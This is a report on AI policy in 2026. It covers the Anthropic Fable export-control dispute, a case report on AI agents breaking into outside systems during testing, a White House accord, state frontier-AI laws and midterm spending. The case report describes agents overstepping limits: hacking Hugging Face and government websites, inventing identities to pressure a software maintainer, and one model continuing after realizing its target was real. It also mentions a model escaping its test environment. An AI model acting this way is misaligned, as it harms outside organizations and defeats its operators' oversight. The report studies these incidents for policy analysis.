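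Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests, and the government lifted the controls. This settlement allowed officials to say they had forced a repair and Anthropic to say it had fixed something minor. The flaw was probably narrow, judging by the public evidence. The main reason to think so is that the comparison with weaker models would be easy to refute if it were false.

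#### Other possible motives

Amazon's warning may not have been the government's only reason for the export controls. Officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access, according to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the flaw and the controls.

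Others saw revenge for the Pentagon dispute, which Sacks denied. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials later also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This supports Sacks a little, because the administration's worry about powerful models went beyond one company it disliked. But it ordered Anthropic and only asked OpenAI, and bad relations with Anthropic may explain the difference.

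### What an official could learn from Amazon

Amazon was an unusually well-informed source with unusually conflicted interests. It was a major investor in Anthropic, sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business and had early access to Mythos. Reporting a flaw put its own money at risk, which made its warning more believable. But Amazon also builds AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so it stood to gain if an Anthropic product disappeared from the market. Officials had no simple way to tell which interest was stronger.

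It isn't clear that Amazon volunteered its feedback on Fable. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked for it. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. If officials did ask, that was sensible, because Amazon had the skill to give a second opinion.

In theory, competing informants protect an official who can't judge the facts alone, if each can prove what the other leaves out. Amazon could show that the safeguards had failed, and Anthropic could show that the failure gave an attacker almost nothing new. But officials needed time to compare these claims, and the letter came less than a day after Amazon's call. When Amodei made his case by phone, the officials had already heard the opposite from a company they trusted.

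The government had a testing center that could have checked Amazon's finding. The center's researchers had worked with Anthropic for almost two years. They examined the safeguards before the controls ended, but no public account shows that they tested the finding before the controls began. Waiting two or three days would have carried some risk if the flaw had been serious, but it would have let the government compare Fable with models already on sale. Axios reported a week later that the administration was also losing technical staff, including the cyber director's head of policy.

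### Does the shutdown discourage candor?

Anthropic had told the government about Mythos early, restricted it voluntarily, submitted Fable for testing and announced the release date in advance. It still lost its two best models for 18 days, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make labs less open with the government.

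The penalty was a direct response to Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable, though, rather than to anything the company had shared with officials. A lab that had shared nothing could have received the same letter. Still, the government would have been less likely to see Fable as a threat if Anthropic hadn't spent two months describing Mythos as one.

Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), wrote that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't count as national security threats because they hadn't passed the level set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government first. A lab whose next model is close to that level now has a reason to understate its capabilities slightly,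 or to avoid the test that would reveal them.

The shutdown also made the promise of a voluntary system less credible, because a lab could follow the voluntary process completely and still lose its product overnight. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different legal power, and the result was what one person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime".

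So far, the most visible result has been more access for the government. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick reports of serious flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that the planned share sale gave Anthropic a strong reason to end the dispute. OpenAI later gave its Astra models the highest danger rating for hacking under its own rules, so the shutdown didn't stop every lab from disclosing such dangers.

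However, a lab can give formal access to a model on schedule while its staff become less candid in conversation. No public record captures those informal remarks, so the damage would not appear there. A lab that remembers Amazon's call may also let fewer outside companies examine its models closely, and officials would then lose some of their best-informed second opinions.

### Alarm about hacking, silence about takeover

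Documents from these months show that the government had changed its view of hacking. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to strengthen their defenses and sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, using secret tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could hide its aims from its operators but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't be covered.

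For models that do qualify, the order could give officials more time than some reports suggested. A lab can offer officials up to 30 days to review a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. If the lab then gives those partners a month with the model, officials could have up to two months before the public release. If it skips the partner stage, they have at most 30 days.

The order never mentions loss of control. It mentions AI agents that break into computers only as tools of human criminals whom the attorney general should prosecute. Vance reportedly feared attacks on local services. Sacks accepted the hacking risk but, on the same podcast, rejected the idea that Mythos was "some existential threat". When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use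 that word for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, but the reports of his statement don't suggest that he meant this.

No public evidence from April to July shows that the administration changed its mind about takeover risk. Officials may have discussed it in private, though, and the secret tests may cover more than the order requires.

Anthropic had publicly raised loss of control before the export controls. In April, it publicized Mythos's escape from its test environment. Two days before the controls, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for loss of control, hacking, biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Officials acted on the part of the company's warning that concerned the threat to banks, which they could test with existing methods.

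## Case report, July to November 2026: AI agents that broke into outside systems and the White House accord

On July 21, 2026, three weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable model, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed their own incidents, and several cases involved government websites. Nobody had told the agents to attack these organizations. Officials now had real examples of AI systems acting outside their operators' control, but they got most of the facts from the companies responsible.

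### Who found the break-ins

The July victim, Hugging Face, detected the intruder itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company had removed the intruder and told law enforcement, but didn't know whose AI model was behind the attack. Staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but those models' safety filters blocked the work, so they used a freely available model.

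Five days later, OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the cause and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) pointed out a less flattering detail from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI realized that its agents were the attacker only after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. In the talk, OpenAI also traced the trouble to a training run that began on May 7, while the first disclosure had described only an internal evaluation.

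OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and within a day had found break-ins at three organizations, the earliest from April, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It contacted the organizations on July 27, and the two it was able to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not discover a fourth case, from January, until August, and finding all four took a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. By early August, Meta had become the third lab to disclose a break-in during safety testing (Nolan, 2026).

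Anthropic released its bad news soon after a competitor did, as economic theory predicts companies will. But it doesn't seem to have been holding back something it knew, because by its own account it hadn't looked for incidents. Officials can't easily tell a lab that has had no incidents from one that has never searched for them.

Britain's AI Security Institute did find one case without a lab's help. On July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, and staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that they had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

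AISI could reconstruct all this because it ran the test and had the records, as a lab normally would. It was also partly responsible for the result. Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had turned off some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they must not do online.

The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the labs' products, a possibility that the law firm says some commentators raised. Hugging Face reported an unidentified attacker to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, and AISI caught similar behavior on its own systems.

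### How governments found out

Governments often didn't learn of the break-ins for months. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the site had refused it some information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, and notified the government 30 days after that, on September 10. OpenAI sent the notice by email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws.

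The Australian agency that runs the site took five more days to tell the country's signals intelligence agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese found out the following weekend, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and his government began its own forensic investigation. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had reached no patient records.

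In the United States, outside researchers found one of the cases by searching public web records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Transluce, reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website on June 17, including a crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. The researchers told the department on September 25, the day The New York Times published the story.

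OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also misused Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites, though they obtained only public data. *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* (Hindustan Times) reports that OpenAI said it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks" and that none of the incidents was a breach. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that government systems could face this kind of accidental intrusion.

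In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, none of which the department processed (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that the tip was marked as spam.

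| Who was affected | Date of incident | Who told them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Nobody, since its own staff caught it | – |
| Three organizations in Anthropic's first review | From April | Anthropic on July 27 (it had reached two by July 30) | Up to almost four months |
| Australian Medicare statistics site | June 18 | OpenAI on September 10 | 84 days |
| US Education Department | June 17 | Transluce on September 25 | 100 days |
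| US State Department | May and August | Anthropic on October 8 | More than four months for the earliest |
| Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, by October 9 | Up to 83 days |

The labs could often say they hadn't known about the activity, but in some cases OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it at all, according to Reuters' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. Sam Altman said the company was trying to balance openness against the time it needed to understand enormous activity logs, and hadn't been as fast as it would have liked. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehavior that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

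### What officials could check for themselves

An agency can usually check whether an intruder did any damage. The Education Department reviewed its systems and found no sign of harm, the SEC said it knew of no unauthorized access to nonpublic information, and Australia could call on its signals agency for help. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its systems from more than 17,000 recorded events.

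It is much harder to tell from outside whose agent was responsible. Transluce found suspicious activity on websites of the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but couldn't show that OpenAI's agents were behind it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*.

Only the operator's records can show why an agent broke into an outside system. Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because testers had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. That is plausible, but the same post reports that in four runs an older model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion. An official who had seen only the victims' logs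 couldn't have distinguished between the two.

In October, the White House said in a statement on the Anthropic incidents that the company "informed us" that the activity had ceased (quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). The statement did not indicate that anyone in government had confirmed this.

### From warnings to a White House accord

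In mid-September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on "pacing the frontier", which warned that people might lose control of AI. Other technology leaders joined him in calling for slower development. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that the essay followed a viral post by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly and wrote that the technology "will kill us all". On September 23 Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council to set international standards. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the pessimistic warnings and put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero.

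President Trump sided with Huang. In a September post he called the safety concerns a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites*.

On September 29 Trump hosted the industry's leaders and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Amodei, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Hindustan Times reported that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but didn't sign. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story came out in the middle of Altman's speech at a product launch, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day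 of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The accord is one page long. Its signatories promised four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
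4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord's measures have no legal force. The text says only that it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". It names no common auditor or standard test, Business Standard observed, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Those meetings carry some legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

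None of the four layers sends findings outside the company, either. The auditor and the internal team report to the board, so an accurate and alarming audit might never reach the government. This was a large omission for a government that had just learned of break-ins months after they happened.

Trump signed the order renaming AI "super intelligence" on the same day. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about February 1, 2027). Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. Trump told them to consult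 public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, which gives safety advocates a formal chance to contribute that they lacked when officials were drafting the June order on model testing.

### Did the incidents make loss of control credible?

Some officials now described the danger in the terms safety advocates use. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had rejected licensing for AI in 2024, told CNN in September 2026 that the incidents on government websites were "another example of a loss of human control". Albanese said the agent in the Medicare case "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". That week he joined other world leaders in a statement warning that efforts to contain AI weren't keeping up with its development.

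The White House's documents changed too. The June order treated AI agents that break into computers only as tools of human criminals. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' alignment and stop models from entering systems on their own. The federal guidance on agents that escape their operators' control followed in October. These changes are hard to explain without the summer's incidents.

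But officials came to believe in a narrower risk than takeover, namely that an agent can break into a website nobody told it to attack. The agents were mostly pursuing small assigned tasks, such as looking up a statistic, and did little lasting damage. Obernolte proposed training models on human values as a remedy, which is a job for the labs. The Force described Anthropic's incidents in the language of computer crime, as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of systems. Trump dismissed the safety concerns in the same month that OpenAI reported the government website incidents, so the evidence apparently didn't persuade him.

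### Did the labs turn the alarm into self-policing?

Several facts support this reading. The companies whose agents had broken into outside systems promised at the White House to supervise themselves. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his adviser, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The Biden administration had obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023, when models were much weaker.

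Defenders of the accord can reply that it goes further than those promises because it adds board oversight and outside audits of the companies' own controls. Huang argued that safety is how a company earns trust. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for common standards, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Some labs had been asking for more oversight, which weakens the self-policing reading. In June Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing. He and Altman had just asked the UN for international standards, and both supported a slowdown. Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China, and in May he had balked at a voluntary testing order. So he probably didn't need the labs to talk him out of binding rules.

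The labs could still have influenced the accord's details, just as phone calls from executives apparently changed the June order. A leaked draft exposed that change, but without one for the accord, outsiders can't tell who wrote it or whether any company weakened it. The safest conclusion is that the incidents created pressure to act, Trump's dislike of regulation kept the accord voluntary, and the companies accepted terms that put little burden on them.

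The White House added to the arrangement ten days later. On October 9, after Anthropic reported the visa applications and other incidents, the Force declared that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix the problems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described this as a more active stance. The Force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but announced no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the directive, the Force's first "action", had raised doubts. By late October the companies were still asking for clearer instructions on what to report.

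### Officials tire of AI executives

Amodei had attended the September 29 meeting without mentioning the incidents on government websites. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official complaining that "they were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. According to the Force, the company discovered the incidents in late September, so it took less than three weeks to report them, faster than OpenAI was in Australia. But the official's anger is understandable, because Amodei had just signed a promise to keep models out of other people's systems.

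Other complaints were about the warnings themselves. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to object to his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, found it hard to imagine a group more "out of touch with everyday Americans". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, concluded instead that the public can't trust billionaires with decisions about its safety. Regulators wondered why the labs so often released bad news on Friday evenings or at weekends. Anthropic caused further confusion by proposing a safety bill and then retreating from parts of it.

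These remarks are weak evidence of what anyone privately believed about the danger, because they came less than two weeks before the midterm elections and some were campaign messages. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, urged his party to make an issue of the industry's money. Moreno and Curtis complained about how executives talk, but they may still have thought the executives' warnings were true.

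Still, the complaints suggest that lab chiefs had become poor messengers for general warnings. Their own conduct made it easy to doubt them. A leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, which Basu mentions, included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both statements could be sincere, but a senator who hears them together may suspect a sales pitch or wonder why the company doesn't stop. But in April, Anthropic had changed minds in Washington with a specific claim about hacking that others could test.

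Late disclosure damages that second kind of message too, because an official who feels misled about visa forms will be slower to believe the next private briefing. The labs also now have more reason to be guarded with the government. According to Curi, Anthropic and OpenAI are both targets of a developing FTC investigation, and the FTC's chairman helps lead the body they are supposed to report to.

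Outside investigators avoid some of this suspicion if they can see the records. According to Anthropic, an agreement it signed in September lets METR read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact with METR. Anthropic's agreement is the better model for giving officials an account they can trust, but it initially runs for only eight weeks, and METR can't extend it without the company's consent.

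## Laws and elections: where advocates won and lost

By the time the labs signed the White House accord, California, New York and Illinois had passed binding laws on the most advanced AI models. All three laws draw partly on a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Safety advocates helped write that bill, so the laws are a good record of which of the advocates' demands politicians would accept.

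### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got the idea for SB 1047 at "A.I. salons" where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post by a supporter, credits many of the bill's specifics to three co-sponsors: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a year earlier.

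The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training such a model, test it, and be able to shut it down. They could also have been liable for some catastrophic harms. A new state board would have set standards for audits. The bill would not have created a licensing system, according to an analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

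OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic gave it qualified support, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports that 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

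*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense industry lobbying campaign against SB 1047. The Assembly still passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

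A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models, whatever people use them for. He had objected to both of those features in SB 1047, so his stated objections can't fully explain the veto. The more important difference is probably that SB 1047 would have regulated what companies do, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The industry also cared about this difference, so its lobbying may well have mattered. But Newsom had his own reasons to protect a large local industry, and senior members of his party had made the veto politically easier.

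### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, including the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, for a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill but recommended more transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, and one of the writers was Deborah Raji, who had criticized Congress's attention to extinction.

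The report also said that evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and most of its examples came from the labs. OpenAI had written that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Wiener's office then made the labs' safety reports part of its case for regulating them, quoting the report's remark that companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps".

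Wiener's new bill still grew weaker as it moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that the bill's supporters made to satisfy opponents. Supporters dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year. They also made companies' assessments of models used in-house confidential.

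A $1 million penalty is small for a frontier lab. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Was this the AI election?*), or about $1 million every 16 minutes.

| Demand in SB 1047 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Written safety plans for the largest models | Law in California, New York and Illinois |
| Outside audits | Cut from SB 53, but law in Illinois from 2028 |
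| The ability to shut a model down | Left out of SB 53, but back in federal proposals in autumn 2026 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Left out of SB 53, though a broader federal liability draft appeared in October 2026 |
| A state board to oversee the labs | Left out of SB 53 |

Without the advocates, California would probably have had no law on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. The AI bills Newsom listed as recently signed dealt with deepfakes, privacy and similar harms, which suggests what the legislature would have passed on its own. Two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. They kept the issue before the legislature for a second year, after SB 1047's defeat might have ended the effort.

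The second attempt succeeded partly because of the labs. Anthropic supported SB 53, which made it harder for opponents to argue that no frontier lab could accept the bill. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as turning the labs' voluntary commitments into law, so companies that kept those commitments had little to fear from it. The law advocates won was therefore close to what the labs had already agreed to do.

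### What labs must now tell governments

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published.

Companies send their summaries of risks from internal use only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must usually file within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Legislators will see only anonymous totals, in annual reports starting in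 January 2027.

The definition of an incident leaves a large gap. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without an injury, but only if the model deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site hurt nobody, so a lab could probably have legally withheld both cases from California. The committee's list of concessions includes limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", which may turn out to be the most damaging concession the advocates made.

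New York's RAISE Act, written by Assembly Member Alex Bores, was stricter before Governor Kathy Hochul reworked it in December 2025. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, described her in headlines as gutting the bill and trying to turn it into California's SB 53. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers.

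Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted that month. Illinois legislators were already considering audits in early 2025, before the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, though that alarm may have made the bill easier to pass. The audit requirement became law ten months after advocates gave up the same demand in California, which is a reason for them to keep proposing measures that one state has rejected.

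### The fight to override state laws

Federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, could have undone all of this. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed it, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Two days earlier he had reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children online and artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn then decided the exceptions were too weak, withdrew her support and led the effort to strike the whole provision.

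Blackburn's compromise is the best evidence of which opponents mattered. Her state has a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated exceptions for laws protecting artists and children, but not for laws about catastrophic risk. If safety advocates had been the only opponents, the moratorium would probably have passed. Republican governors and attorneys general of both parties also wanted to keep their states' powers, which made it easier for Republican senators to vote against their leadership.

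Safety advocates worked against the moratorium, and so did Anthropic, whose chief executive criticized it publicly. But the Senate would probably have voted the same way without them. The advocates gained more from the vote than they contributed to it, since it saved SB 53, which California passed two months later.

Supporters of preemption tried again by attempting to attach it to the annual defense bill, but failed. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that the order "neutered" the states. That now looks too strong, because an order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed the toughest of the three laws seven months later.

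Trump's own coalition was divided too. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Toscano blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on the influence of David Sacks, whom he called a "representative of Big Tech", and wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to prohibit preemption.

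### Super PACs for and against regulation

Both sides of the debate over AI rules also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light national rules. Public First, run by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, supports candidates who favor stricter rules. The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

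| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent more, which few people expected when the industry's group announced its funding. But half of that side's money came from Anthropic, a frontier lab. If Public First acts for Anthropic, it is not strictly a safety advocate, and even if it doesn't, it would have been much smaller without the company. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, but it may also prefer rules that it helped shape.

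*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes other safety donations by individual researchers and Guardrails Alliance, a group supported by tech workers that had raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began giving because he feared that a rich and ruthless opponent would frighten politicians into silence.

Lab employees also reduced the money on the industry's side. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he dropped the second donation after OpenAI's staff revolted. That donation would have been more than Public First spent on any single race, and no campaign group could have stopped it alone.

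The win counts are nearly useless as a measure of influence. Leading the Future often backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* cites two Trump-endorsed Texas Republicans who avoided runoffs by winning more than half the vote in their primaries. Public First chose closer races, so it was bound to lose more of them.

Most of the money also went into primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October, so neither deserves much credit or blame for the November results.

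### Races that test what the money bought

The most expensive test was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him.

Bores's loss doesn't prove that industry money can end a regulator's career. He was one of nine candidates, and Weigel reported that he wasn't close to being the front-runner when the attacks began in November 2025, and that they gave his campaign a lift. He might have lost by more if the industry had ignored him. The race is better evidence against the power of the safety side's money, since that side spent nearly twice as much as the industry and he still lost.

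Money more plausibly changed the result of Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. She won narrowly in March after a Public First affiliate spent about $1.6 million to support her, and advertising could easily have decided a race that close. But her rival was a progressive who might also have voted for AI regulation, so Public First may have changed who holds the seat without changing many votes on AI. Foushee does co-chair the House Democrats' commission on AI, so she may have more influence than a newcomer would.

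Scott Wiener, who won Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco, is a similar case. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reports that one of his rivals had suggested he would end up beholden to Big Tech, and that another also campaigned on safety. San Francisco would probably have elected somebody in favor of regulation anyway, but Wiener has already written two frontier AI bills and negotiated one of them into law.

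Manny Rutinel, another Public First candidate, won a swing seat in Colorado. He had sponsored the first broad state AI law, which Colorado later repealed and replaced. The original law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so his victory isn't evidence of support for rules about AI takeover.

The industry's worst result came in South Carolina, where two linked committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Her opponent had attacked data centers and Big Tech, as had winning Democrats in many other places, but Republicans were losing nearly everywhere.

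Backing a winning candidate doesn't guarantee donors the policies they want, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who benefited most from the group's support, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

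The money may have mainly affected legislators who were never targeted. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide not to sponsor a bill, and there is no record of such decisions. Eliosoff and other donors were trying to remove the fear of being targeted. If they succeeded, the evidence will be in the bills the new Congress proposes rather than in their candidates' win rate.

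### How much voters cared about AI

Democrats won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The law firm called AI a "newly prominent issue" and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer, that AI hadn't decided people's votes except in some local contests.

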